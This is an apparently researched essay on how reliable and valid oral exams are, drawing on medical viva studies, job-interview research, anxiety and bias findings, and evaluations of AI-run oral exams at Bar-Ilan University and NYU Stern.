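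*Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning* (Vaughan, Orrock and Grace, 2017) reports on a viva in which fifteen osteopathy students in Australia took five ten-minute stations. The five examiners were trained with a manual, a video and a 90-minute session, and all used the same marking scheme. Each examiner used a different patient's history but asked the same questions, including what the student would do if the patient were older or younger. Reliability was 0.88 when measured by alpha, but fell to 0.53 when Vaughan and colleagues used generalisability theory to account for differences between stations.

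They calculate that 18 stations would be needed for a reliability of 0.80, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer. They can't tell whether the unreliability comes from the examiners or the cases, because each examiner had only one case. They suspect the examiners, since earlier work had found the cases about equally difficult. But cases that are equally difficult on average can still suit different students, which is what case specificity means.

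Training and shared criteria are useful, particularly where examiners have been setting their own standards, but they can't compensate for questions that cover too little. The Hot Case examiners agreed almost perfectly by the time they submitted their marks, and the exam's reliability was still 0.42.

### One conversation about one submission

Universities can rarely give each student eight stations. The University of Sydney's *What we learned from 400+ Interactive Oral Assessments in STEM* describes how staff gave more than 400 students a single ten-minute conversation each, with three or four going on at once in a large room. It notes that marking a 3,000-word report takes at least 15 minutes, so the two can take similar amounts of staff time.

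Ellis and colleagues examined an even larger class for *Oral exams at scale in introductory computing* (2026). Sarne and colleagues report that 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams, which took about 180 hours of staff time in total. The two scores correlated at 0.34. If the exams were equivalent, 0.34 estimates the reliability of each, and the two together would have a reliability of about 0.51. Reaching 0.80 would take about eight exams per student, or some 720 hours at the same rate. Any real change in what a student knew between the exams would also lower the correlation, so 0.34 may understate the reliability.

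The same calculation for the other exams gives an idea of what one short examination is worth.

| Exam | What one examination consists of | Reliability of one | Number needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care viva | One station | 0.16 | About 20 |
| Osteopathy viva | One ten-minute station | 0.18 | 18 |
| Hot Case | One 20-minute case with two examiners | 0.27 | 11 |
| Introductory computing | One five-minute exam | 0.34 | About 8 |

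Torab-Miandoab and colleagues give a more optimistic range of 6 to 10 cases or examiners. Sabqat and colleagues' viva did better still, with 0.70 to 0.79 from just two problems. But each student had only one of the four examiners, so a harsh examiner's students would have looked weaker, and the analysis would have counted this as a real difference between students.

Reliability also depends on who takes the exam. The intensive care candidates had all passed a written paper first, so they were probably closer in ability than a typical university class. When students differ more, the same amount of error is less likely to change their ranking.

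A more important difference is that a specialist exam uses a handful of cases to predict how a doctor will treat thousands of patients, while an examiner who asks about one essay may want to know only whether the student understands that essay. It then doesn't matter how the student would have done on a different topic. Much of what counts as error in the medical exams is therefore not error here, so a ten-minute conversation should be more reliable than the table suggests.

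The size of this gain in reliability is unknown. Sarne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between two sittings of their AI-run exam, but the sittings covered different programs, so they couldn't separate measurement error from real differences in how well students understood each program. They propose examining students twice on the same submission with new questions, which would resolve this problem for their exam. The same study should be done with human examiners.

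Part of the problem also remains within a single submission. An essay's author may understand the argument but not the statistics, so the examiner has to choose which parts to ask about. If a conversation about one part has a reliability of 0.30, conversations about two parts would have a combined reliability of 0.46, and five would have 0.68. An examiner can learn more about each part through long chains of follow-ups like those in Turing's imaginary viva, but if there is time for only two chains, each would need a reliability of about 0.52 to match the five shorter conversations. For a pass/fail check, it is probably better to cover several parts and save the long chains for answers that raise doubts.

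But if the university wants to know whether the student has mastered the course, the submission is again one case among many, and the low figures in the table are a better guide. Several short vivas during the year would then be more useful than one long one at the end.

Narrowing the subject doesn't solve the problem of a harsh examiner. In a course with weekly interviews, like the one in Utah where students complained about harsh assistants, giving each student a different assistant every week would at least share the harsh ones more evenly. If each student has only one conversation, the university could record them all and have a second person independently mark the doubtful ones. This deals with harsh marking but not with an unlucky choice of questions.

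Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving additional cases to candidates with borderline results. If a different examiner assesses them, this addresses variation between examiners as well as between cases. In a class of 400 where a fifth of the students are close to the pass mark, a second ten-minute conversation with each would take about 13 hours. The university would have to include students just above the mark as well as those just below it, or it would correct unfair fails but not undeserved passes.

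## Do oral scores measure understanding or something else?

Suppose a university questions its borderline students a second time and their scores hardly change. The examiners are evidently measuring something consistently, but it could be how well the students talk rather than how well they understand their work.

Testing specialists look for two kinds of evidence that a score is valid. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing. For example, students who do well in a viva about their program should also do well when they have to modify it under supervision. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with things the exam isn't meant to measure. Among students who understand their programs equally well, the fluent, confident or good-looking ones shouldn't score higher. The comparison has to be between students with equal understanding because people usually speak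 more fluently about things they understand, so even a perfect examiner's scores would correlate with fluency to some extent.

Unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with other scores. If two tests measure exactly the same thing, their expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The five-minute computing exams had an estimated reliability of 0.34, so their expected correlation with a written test of the same thing with reliability 0.80 would be √(0.34 × 0.80), or about 0.52. A modest correlation between a viva and a written test is therefore weak evidence that the viva measures the wrong thing.

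### What job interviews predict

Psychologists have studied the validity of job interviews for decades, and it helps that employers can see how well the people they hire do the job. In this research, validity is the correlation between interview scores and job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. In a structured interview, the employer decides in advance what to ask and how to score the answers. In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask what they like and form an overall impression.

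An interview's validity is the correlation between interview scores and job performance. For years the standard estimates were 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered them to 0.42 and 0.19 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. If scores follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.42 means that, of two randomly chosen candidates, the one who interviewed better is also the better worker about 64% of the time. At 0.19, it is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

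The new figures come from reanalysing two earlier meta-analyses, one from 1994 and one from 2014.

| Estimate | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 data, as observed | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Corrected for unreliable supervisor ratings | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Also corrected for range restriction (the old standard figures) | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 2014 data, as observed | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 2014 data, as corrected by Sackett and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.18 |
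| Their combined estimate | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Two supervisors often rate the same worker differently, and the first correction adjusts for this. The ratings' reliability is about 0.60, and dividing 0.21 by its square root gives 0.27.

The second correction, for range restriction, caused the dispute. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire. If they hire the people who interviewed best, those people's interview scores will be close together, and the correlation between scores and performance will be weaker than it would be among all applicants. The 1994 meta-analysis estimated the size of this effect from 14 of 245 studies and raised all the figures by about 40%.

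Sackett and colleagues object that many studies interview people who already have the job and were hired another way, such as through an ability test. This was true of 74% of the studies in the 2014 meta-analysis. These workers' interview scores would be unusually close together only if the ability test had picked much the same people as the interview would have. When the two methods correlate at 0.5 or less, the correction for this narrower spread should generally be under 10%.

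Critics think this goes too far. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that range restriction can exist even when there is no trustworthy estimate of it. They cite older meta-analyses in which studies of applicants and of existing workers gave similar validities, and take this as a sign that range restriction is similar in both. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, add that comparisons in the new ranking of selection methods are misleading because only some of its figures are corrected for range restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, answer that most of these complaints are unrelated to their principle of correcting cautiously.

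The dispute matters a lot for how interviews rank against ability tests, but much less for vivas. Structured interviews have higher figures than unstructured ones in every row of the table. The gap between them grew mainly because of the 2014 data, since removing the range correction from the 1994 figures shrinks both by about the same proportion.

But Huffcutt and Murphy (2023) point out in *Structured interviews* that the average of 0.42 has a spread of 0.24 in either direction. At the bottom of that range, a structured interview is no better than an average unstructured one.

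Supervisors' ratings are also a poor measure of job performance. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that actual performance accounts for only a small part of the differences in ratings, which makes every selection method look worse than it is. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* describes an opposite error, in which interviews look better than they are because likeable people get higher marks from both the interviewer and the supervisor. The same could happen if a university checked viva scores against coursework grades from teachers who knew the students.

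### Interviews with random answers

In 1979, the Texas legislature made a Houston medical school admit 50 more applicants. The school had already rejected them, largely because of unstructured interviews. A year after their training ended, these students had done about as well as the ones the school had preferred. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) cite this case in *Belief in the unstructured interview* and ask why people trust such interviews anyway.

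In one study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers were also told the student's earlier average and that it was the best single predictor. Some interviewers could ask anything. Others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. For about half of this second group, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully after a break in the middle, and instead said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet. "Do you drink much coffee?" would get a yes and "Do you study every night?" a no.

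None of these interviews broke down. Afterwards, interviewers rated on a 4-point scale how far they agreed that they had got valuable information. The average rating was 3.31 after random answers, 3.00 after truthful yes-or-no answers and 3.12 after free conversation. These differences could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that random answers made interviewers less confident.

The interviews also made the predictions worse. Predictions about students the participants had interviewed correlated with the real grades at 0.31, compared with 0.61 for students they hadn't met. Repeating the earlier average would have given 0.65. Dana and colleagues think the participants gave too little weight to that average, the one useful number, because they had so much else to think about.

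In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews, which neither helped nor hurt their predictions. When the researchers told them that half the interviews were random, they still judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be genuine. In a third experiment, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none. The first experiment used only five interviewees and the second only eight, so the accuracy figures depend heavily on who those people were. The result about confidence depends less on this.

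An examiner who asked why a program resets its counters would notice a random answer, because the question has right and wrong answers. The interviewers at Carnegie Mellon, by contrast, were beginners trying to predict something that a chat reveals little about. So the experiments don't show that examiners can't recognize a nonsensical answer. They give more reason to worry about vague answers, which an examiner can fill in from their own knowledge, and about overall impressions.

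Dana and colleagues also describe a job candidate who arrived 25 minutes late because she had been given the wrong time. She thought she was early, so she was calm, and one interviewer admired her composure. Nobody asked anything that would have tested this impression. Follow-up questions in a viva can fail in the same way. If the examiner already thinks the student understands the program, the most useful next question is one the student would probably get wrong if they didn't understand it.

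### What structure changes

In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) review 15 ways to structure an interview. Seven concern the questions, such as basing them on an analysis of the job and asking everyone the same ones. The other eight concern the marking, such as scoring each answer separately and using a scale that describes what a good answer contains. The interviews in the research they surveyed used about six of the 15.

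If everyone gets the same questions, nobody scores higher for getting easier ones. Scoring each answer as it is given makes it harder for one good story, or a pleasant manner, to raise the whole mark. Both seem necessary. In one experiment that Levashina and colleagues describe, interviewers were biased against overweight applicants. Structuring only the questions reduced the bias, and structuring the marking as well eliminated it.

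Structure also reduces the effect of charm on interview ratings, but doesn't eliminate it. Psychologists use the term impression management for behavior such as smiling, flattering the interviewer and talking up one's achievements. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) cites a meta-analysis in which impression management correlated at 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with ratings of job performance. Levashina and colleagues report from the same meta-analysis that the correlation between what candidates said to impress interviewers and their ratings fell from 0.27 in loosely structured interviews to 0.17 in highly structured ones. For body language, it fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

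Structured interviews also showed smaller differences between racial groups. An early meta-analysis found a gap of 0.32 standard deviations between White and minority applicants in loosely structured interviews and 0.23 in highly structured ones. In ten later studies of structured interviews, differences by race, sex and disability together averaged almost exactly zero. The older studies may have found larger gaps partly because their interviewers more often rated candidates at the end instead of after each question, although Levashina and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results.

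One of the 15 components, limiting follow-up questions, is a problem for vivas, because a viva without follow-ups is much like a written exam read aloud. But only 27% of the 104 interviews in Levashina and colleagues' survey had this limit, so the advantage of structured interviews probably doesn't depend on it. An examiner can fix the topics, the time and the marking scale and still choose follow-ups freely.

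Giving examiners too much freedom is unfair, however. In *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating*, Brownlie describes research on oral exams in Norwegian secondary schools, where the discussion after a student's presentation lasted from 7 to 23 minutes. The same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50. Brownlie recommends that examiners agree on standard prompts for their follow-ups.

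### Anxiety and first impressions

Oral exams make students more nervous than written ones. Hahn, Kropp and colleagues (2017), in *Test anxiety in medical school is unrelated to academic performance*, followed 48 German medical students through a written and an oral physiology exam. On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, they averaged 50.9 half an hour before the written exam and 63.3 half an hour before the oral, a rise of more than one standard deviation. The students had only just learned when their oral would take place, which probably added to their anxiety.

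More anxiety doesn't necessarily mean lower marks. Hahn and colleagues found that anxiety before the written exam was unrelated to results on that exam, but they couldn't test whether anxiety affected oral scores because the oral was pass/fail. *Empowering medical students* reports a correlation of −0.18 between anxiety and scores in a practical clinical exam, which could be due to chance with 62 students.

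Research on job interviews gives a similar number from more data. Powell and Bonaccio's *Understanding interview anxiety* reports an average correlation of −0.19 between anxiety and interview performance across 30 studies. If a viva had the same correlation and failed 20% of the class, it would fail about 25% of students who were one standard deviation more anxious than average and about 15% of those one standard deviation less anxious.

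Some of this could be fair, since badly prepared people have good reason to be nervous. But Zhang, Powell and Bonaccio (2022), in *The role of fear of negative evaluation in interview anxiety*, found almost no correlation between the interview anxiety of 128 job applicants and their supervisors' later ratings. If anxious people interview worse but work just as well, the interview is penalising something irrelevant. The two correlations come from different groups of people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

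Interviewers may also mark candidates down just for seeming anxious. Jeske, Shultz and Owen (2018), in *Perceived interviewee anxiety and performance in telephone interviews*, found that acted anxiety made student raters judge candidates less hireable. Experienced interviewers might be more forgiving.

Practice helps with nerves. In *Empowering medical students*, students who had taken part in a practice exam run by other students were about 0.7 standard deviations less anxious at the real one. Carolyn Aslan, who trains staff at Cornell University to give oral exams, recommends explaining the format in advance and starting with easy questions, according to WHYY's *Perfect homework, blank stares* (2026). She adds that a one-to-one conversation is sometimes the first time a teacher hears from a quiet student.

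Starting gently has a drawback, because examiners form impressions while putting the student at ease. Levashina and colleagues cite research linking interviewers' first impressions from small talk to their later ratings and to real job offers. They suggest eliminating small talk, limiting it or making it the same for everyone. For a viva, the last option seems best, perhaps with an easy opening question that carries no marks. A student's earlier grades can also give examiners an impression before the viva starts, so it would be sensible to withhold them.

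### Language, accent and disability

People disagree about whether oral exams are harder for students working in a second language. Brownlie thinks they can be, because a student who understands the subject well may need more time to express it. In the University of Sydney's *‘Tell me what you learned’*, teachers at the university's business school take the opposite view. They say that students can get their ideas across in conversation without perfect grammar, and that an examiner who doesn't follow an answer can ask what the student meant.

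Neither gives figures, and both could be right about different students. A student who writes well but speaks slowly is at a disadvantage in a ten-minute viva, while one who speaks easily but makes grammatical mistakes may be at a disadvantage in an essay. Extra time in the viva would help the slow speaker without making the questions easier.

Accent could lower a student's marks even if their grammar and speed are perfect, if examiners mishear answers or think less of the speaker. A university that records its vivas could check this by having some markers listen to the recordings while others read transcripts. If students with strong accents regularly got lower marks from the listeners than from the readers, the difference would have to come from how they sounded.

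Interview studies offer only limited reassurance about disability. Levashina and colleagues combined three studies of structured interviews, with 431 participants, and found that disabled applicants scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than others, a difference that could be due to chance. In this research, actors typically played the disabled applicants on video and students rated them. This design can test whether raters are prejudiced, but not whether the format stops a disabled person from giving a good answer, which is the problem for the students who stammer in Hurst's article.

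Whether an oral score should include speaking skill depends on whether the course teaches it. Huffcutt and Murphy make a similar distinction between jobs. Speaking well is reasonable to assess in a salesperson, but for a tax accountant it is a source of error, because a lively candidate could beat a better accountant who seems a little distant. A law school might reasonably give marks for oral argument, but a programming course that wants to know whether students understand their code should not give marks for speaking well.

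### Written exams have biases too

Written exam scores may also reflect more than understanding. The students in Hahn and colleagues' study were more anxious and had faster heart rates before the written exam than at the start of term. *Mathematics Anxiety and Statistics Anxiety* found that the factors it studied, including mathematics and statistics anxiety, together accounted for 17.3% of the differences in psychology students' performance in written statistics exams. It also cites an earlier study that found anxiety had stronger effects in oral exams than in written ones.

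Written answers can also fail to show what a student knows, as the Finnish student's ambiguous answer about event listeners may have done. So before rejecting a viva because its scores partly reflect something besides understanding, a university should compare the viva with whatever it would use instead, for the same students and the same work.

### A study that would settle it

The medical reliability studies compared examiners with each other and cases with each other, so they can't show whether the candidates understood what they were talking about. Payan and colleagues knew who had written each paper, but not how well the writer understood it. A direct test would compare viva scores with a separate measure of how well each student understands the same work. Such tests seem to be rare, and without them nobody can say how often a viva passes students who don't understand their work, or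 fails students who do.

A study of about 200 programming students could do this. Each student would submit a program, but the researchers could give a third of them an AI-written program instead, with an evening to study it, to make sure that enough students understood their code poorly.

Each student would then spend a supervised hour on practical tasks with their program, without AI. They might predict what it would print after a change, find a planted bug, and add a small feature. Software could mark most of this, so neither speaking ability nor a marker's liking for the student would affect the result. Each student would also have two vivas on the program, with different examiners and different questions. Half the students would do the vivas first, in case taking either test helped them with the other.

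The examiners should predict each student's score on the practical tasks twice, first from the program and the student's earlier grades, and again after the viva. Dana and colleagues argue that an interview's validity means little unless we know how well the same interviewers would have predicted without it. If the second predictions were no better than the first, the viva would have added only to the examiners' confidence. The viva marks should come from a separate group of examiners who question the students without seeing any grades.

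The researchers would also measure how fluently each student talks about an unrelated subject, and how anxious they are just before the viva. If fluent students got higher viva marks than hesitant ones with the same practical scores, fluency was probably raising their marks. This comparison needs reliable practical tasks, because otherwise two students with the same score might differ in how well they understand their programs.

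With 200 students, a correlation of 0.5 between viva and practical scores would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.60. The correlation between the two vivas would show how much unreliable marking had lowered that figure. The design would be harder to use for essays, because there is no program to run and someone has to judge the answers. But markers who had never met the students could mark short supervised tasks, such as identifying which of the essay's conclusions would still hold if one of its sources were wrong.

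## Can an AI conduct and grade the questioning?

Giving 200 students two ten-minute vivas each would take about 67 hours, and each viva would cover only one program. Few universities can do this for every assignment. Language models can question any number of students at any hour, so some universities have started using them as examiners.

An AI examiner has to conduct the conversation and then grade it, and it could be good at one and bad at the other. A model that asks searching questions might still give too much credit for long answers, and even an excellent grader can't reliably judge someone's understanding if the questions in the transcript were bad.

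### Examining a whole class on its own code

Sarne and colleagues built the system that conducted the three-question exchange about signal handlers. In spring 2026, it examined all 247 students on an operating-systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The students were free to use AI on three programming exercises, and sat 546 exams on them. For each exam, the student booked a slot in an unattended room with two cameras and a locked-down computer, and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions in Hebrew or English. The clock stopped while the system generated its next question, which took a median of 28 seconds. If a student wrote that they were panicking, the system was meant to end the exam without a grade and message a teaching assistant, but this never happened.

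Three agents do the work, each a language model with its own instructions (normally Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). The examiner reads the code and asks the questions. The code reviewer marks the code without seeing the conversation. The grader marks the conversation without direct access to the code, although it sees the lines the examiner quoted and the score the examiner gave each answer. A formula then combines the marks:

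final grade = 0.75 × oral score + 0.25 × code quality score.

If one model saw everything, it might score a vague answer too high because the code was clean, or score messy code too high because the student defended it well. But the separation isn't complete, because the grader also receives the code reviewer's assessment of how machine-generated the code looks, which it needs for a separate judgment about authorship. Sarne and colleagues never ran the grader without this assessment to see whether the oral scores changed.

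Before extracting any exam data for analysis, they set five criteria for success. The first three concern the third exercise, on which the AI examined everyone. The other two concern the first two exercises. The course had two lecture groups, of 84 and 163 students. On the first exercise, one group expected the AI exam and the other expected a grade from automatic tests that run the program and check its output. The groups swapped for the second exercise.

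| Prediction | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oral scores are at most weakly related to code quality | Upper end of the 95% interval below 0.30 | −0.073 (−0.205 to 0.063): met |
| Oral scores are related to students' grade averages | Lower end of the interval above 0.10 | 0.419 (0.294 to 0.523): met |
| The relation to grade averages is the stronger of the two | Interval for the difference above zero | 0.489 (0.312 to 0.662): met |
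| Automatic tests barely separate students | Median of at least 90, middle half within 15 points | Median 100, middle half within 2 points: met |
| Students who expect automatic tests do better on them | Higher median on both exercises | No difference on either: not met |

The automatic tests were of little use for ranking students. On the second exercise, 99.4% of the programs scored 90 or more, while the same students' oral scores ranged from 15 to 93. The fifth prediction failed for the same reason, since at least half the students in every group already had full marks.

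### What a correlation with grades can show

Random oral scores would also have met the first criterion, but the other results suggest that these scores weren't just noise. Students' oral scores on two different exercises correlated at 0.313, and their code quality scores at 0.388. If the oral and code quality scores had measured the same thing, they should have correlated with each other at about √(0.313 × 0.388), or 0.35. The upper end of the interval is far below that, so the exam measured something about the students that the code didn't show.

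It is much less clear that the exam measured students' understanding of the program. Suppose a top student lets AI write the whole program and never reads it, while a struggling student works through theirs until they understand every line. A good exam would give the top student a low mark and the struggling student a high one, and both marks would weaken the correlation between exam marks and grade averages. If the correlation were perfect, the exam would be useless, because the university already has everyone's grades.

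One would expect a correlation of 0.419 from a fairly good test of understanding, but also from a test of general programming knowledge or clear writing. A written quiz on operating systems, with no questions about anyone's code, could probably have met the first three criteria.

Sarne and colleagues also compared 121 students' exam scores with their course grades. The average of two oral scores predicted students' grade averages about as well as the grade from one semester-long programming course did. That is impressive for 32 minutes of questioning, but it is further evidence that the exam measures academic standing.

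Answer length accounts for some of the relationship between oral scores and grade averages. Students who typed more got higher oral scores on all three exercises, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44, although they didn't write better code. Fuller explanations are often better, so the longer answers probably deserved some of their extra marks. Controlling for length lowers the correlation between oral scores and grade averages only from 0.415 to 0.349 on the third exercise. On the first, it falls from 0.324 to 0.222, which could be due to chance. A direct test of whether length itself raises scores would be to pad some answers with irrelevant sentences, cut others down to their main point, and mark them again.

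### Consistent marks and repeated mistakes

To test the grader's consistency, the researchers had it mark 50 transcripts five more times each. The marks agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between transcripts) of 0.978. For 44 of the 50 transcripts, all five new marks were within 5 points of each other. The code reviewer was even more consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.999.

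In 148 of 216 reviews, the same code reviewer deducted points from the student for a fault in a file that course staff had supplied for the third exercise. Running the reviewer again to check those marks would have produced nearly the same wrong marks. Staff found the problem because 13 students appealed, and then added 7 points to the code quality score of everyone affected.

Rerunning the grader also can't show how a student would have scored on different questions. The correlation between a student's two oral scores was only 0.313, about the same as for the human examiners in introductory computing. Since the marking was so stable, the low correlation must be due mostly to differences in the questions, in how well the student answered on the day, and in how well they understood each program. Controlling for grade averages lowers the correlation to 0.193, so the two scores share something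 beyond general academic standing. It might be a habit of understanding one's own code, or a habit of writing long answers.

Students who were unhappy with a grade could ask to retake the exam, and the teaching assistant reports granting every request. The last grade counted. In the 58 retakes, the score rose by a median of 11 points. Some students had presumably studied in the meantime, but scores on an exam this variable would tend to rise even if nobody had learned anything. Students mostly retake exams that went badly, and a bad score is partly bad luck.

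Students made five appeals against an oral score, about 1% of the 461 graded results, and staff upheld all five. Sarne and colleagues mention this low rate among the human checks on the system, but it is weak reassurance. A student with an undeserved 95 has no reason to appeal, and one who misunderstands the program may not be able to tell whether a low mark is fair. Two teaching assistants also read samples of the questions and scores and found them sound, but they had no marking scheme and nobody measured how far they agreed.

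### Three models marking one conversation

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a spoken final exam conducted by AI in a course on managing AI products at New York University's Stern School of Business. Students took it at home and recorded themselves by webcam, 36 of them in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. One agent checked the student's identity, another asked about their team project, and a third discussed a business case from the course. Exams lasted 22 minutes on average in the first cohort and 30 in the second. The AI had a summary of each project but not the slides or code, so it couldn't ask about a particular line as the Bar-Ilan system does.

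Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 marked each transcript separately. They gave 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions, such as how well the student framed the problem or designed an experiment, and quoted the transcript as evidence. Each model then read the others' complete assessments, labelled only "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", and could revise its own. Finally, a Claude model acting as chair wrote the grade and the feedback.

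Ipeirotis and Rizakos measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by guessing:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 0.52 means the models disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. The usual standard for good agreement is 0.80.

| | Autumn 2025, before | Autumn 2025, after | Spring 2026, before | Spring 2026, after |
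|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| All three models gave the same mark | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Marks at least 2 points apart | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini's average total minus Claude's (out of 20) | 3.25 | 1.08 | 1.97 | 0.38 |

Gemini was the most lenient grader in the first cohort, with an average total of 16.3, compared with 13.7 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for Claude. After the models read each other's assessments, Gemini's average fell by 1.3 points, while Claude's rose by 0.9 and GPT-5's by 0.3, but Gemini's remained the highest.

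The three models' marks averaged 14.3 both before and after they revised them. Averaging the original marks would therefore have given the class the same average, although some students might have received higher or lower marks. So the rise in alpha doesn't show that the marks became more accurate. Close agreement between the intensive care examiners was similarly hard to interpret, because they could also talk before submitting their scores.

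Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models changed their marks in response to evidence, because the models cited particular moments in the transcript. One model lowered two of its marks in response to the other models' assessments and defended two more. The researchers acknowledge that the models may also have drifted towards whatever marks they saw. Showing the models assessments with deliberately wrong marks would help to distinguish these explanations, since a model that responds to evidence should reject most of the wrong marks.

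Without Gemini, agreement on the total would have been 0.97 in the first cohort and 0.99 in the second. Ipeirotis and Rizakos kept it because they think a lenient marker forces the strict ones to justify their deductions. This is plausible, but they haven't compared the grades with and without Gemini. Claude and GPT-5 might agree so closely because both grade accurately or are too harsh in the same way.

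### The human marks at NYU

In the first cohort, the instructor and the teaching assistant independently graded all 36 exams, and the instructor's grades were similar to Gemini's. After reading the evidence that the stricter models quoted, the instructor accepted most of their lower marks.

The instructor's later agreement is weak evidence that the lower marks were right, because by then the instructor had read the models' arguments. Only the marks the instructor gave before reading them were independent, and those matched the marks of the model that the other two disagreed with. The instructor may have been too generous, partly from knowing that the course had covered some topics badly, or the strict models may have applied too high a standard for undergraduates. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the comparison informal, give no figures for the agreement, and say that a proper validation would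 need examiners to mark a random sample without seeing the models' marks.

Sarne and colleagues had no human examiner mark their exams for comparison, and propose a similar study. They would also measure how well the human examiners agree with each other, because a model can hardly be expected to agree with examiners who disagree among themselves. The study would only show whether the AI marks like a person. Comparing the AI's and the examiners' marks with performance on supervised practical tasks would better show whether either is right.

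One result at NYU suggests that the marks reflected what students had learned. The first cohort averaged only 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, and the instructors realised they had spent too little time on it. They gave the topic more time with the second cohort, and the average rose to 2.70. But the students were different, the examiner had improved, and a newer version of Gemini did part of the marking, so the teaching may not explain the whole rise.

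Teachers can now check the system's marks. According to its website, NYU Stern's *Viva*, they normally do so before releasing grades, and more than 1,000 students have taken an exam. The system flags an exam if the models, after revising their marks, still differ by more than two points on any dimension or more than three on the total. This can't catch a mistake that all the models make, like the one about the faulty file. It may also miss disagreements that disappear when the models read each other's marks. The models' independent marks would probably be a better guide to which exams a human should review.

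### What went wrong in the first cohort

The most common problem at NYU was that the examiner asked several questions at once. In one exam, it asked who the user was, what decision they would make differently, which metric mattered most and which might get worse. Its instructions already required one question at a time, but 31% of its turns that contained a question contained two or more. For the second cohort, Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a program that detects such turns and makes the model try again, which cut the figure to 11%.

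To be fair to students, the marking models had instructions to grade only the parts the student answered when a question had several parts. But a student could then answer the easy part and ignore the hard one without losing marks, so this kind of bad questioning also makes the marks harder to interpret.

The examiner was also supposed to choose one of eight business cases at random. In the first week it chose the same one, about Zillow's home-buying business, in 6 of 7 exams. After the researchers removed that case, it chose one about predictive policing in 14 of 22 exams over two days. Students could have told each other which case to prepare. In the second cohort, ordinary code drew the case, and the examiner used all eight, none in more than 22% of exams. In the Bar-Ilan system, ordinary code also chooses which topics to offer.

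Other problems were harder to fix. When students asked the examiner to repeat a question, it often rephrased the question and changed its meaning, and stricter instructions only partly helped. The examiner also treated five seconds of silence as a lost connection and interrupted students who were thinking. Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't stop the interruptions, so the researchers plan to try 30. The examiner's voice was easier to fix. It was first cloned from a professor's conference speech, and students found it aggressive. A calmer stock voice ended the complaints.

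### What students thought of it

Students filled in surveys after the NYU exam but before getting their grades.

| | Autumn 2025 (30 students) | Spring 2026 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| Enough time to think | 40% | 56% |
| The examiner felt fair | 33% | 56% |
| It tested actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| It measured understanding worse than a written exam | 50% | 41% |
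| It was more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Would prefer a written exam in future | 57% | 53% |
| Would prefer an AI oral exam in future | 13% | 25% |

Most of the answers improved between the cohorts, probably in part because the examiner worked better, although several things changed at once. About two thirds of students said the exam tested their actual understanding, but about a fifth of each cohort thought it did so better than a written exam, and far more thought it did so worse. More students in the second cohort complained that it was unfair for different people to get different questions.

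The format suited some students better than others. Several students with accommodations for anxiety found the AI less stressful than their usual exams. An international student said the difficulty was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than the material. Typing answers gives students time to revise their wording. Students at Bar-Ilan typed theirs and could also choose their language.

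At Bar-Ilan, students initially expected the automatic tests to reflect their understanding better than the AI exam would. The first group to take the AI exam liked it less than they had expected to, but ratings rose after the third exercise, when almost everyone was taking it for the second time. Only half of those who took that exam completed both surveys, and that half had higher scores than the rest.

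Students' impressions are a poor guide to how well such a system works. *Socratic Mind* (Lee, Hung and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI tool of the same name in an online introductory computing course at a US university. Instructors write the opening questions, and the tool follows up on what students type or say. The researchers randomly assigned 579 students to an optional, extra-credit assignment with the tool on either the third or the fourth unit, but analyzed only the 171 who completed both the assignment and a survey on time.

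Of the students who answered open questions about their thinking skills, 69% said that the tool had improved their problem-solving. But in the group that used it on the third unit, students who felt they had learned more did worse on that unit's quiz (a correlation of −0.30) and test (−0.35). Feeling that they had learned was therefore no sign that students would do well, though weaker students may have gained more from the tool and still scored lower.

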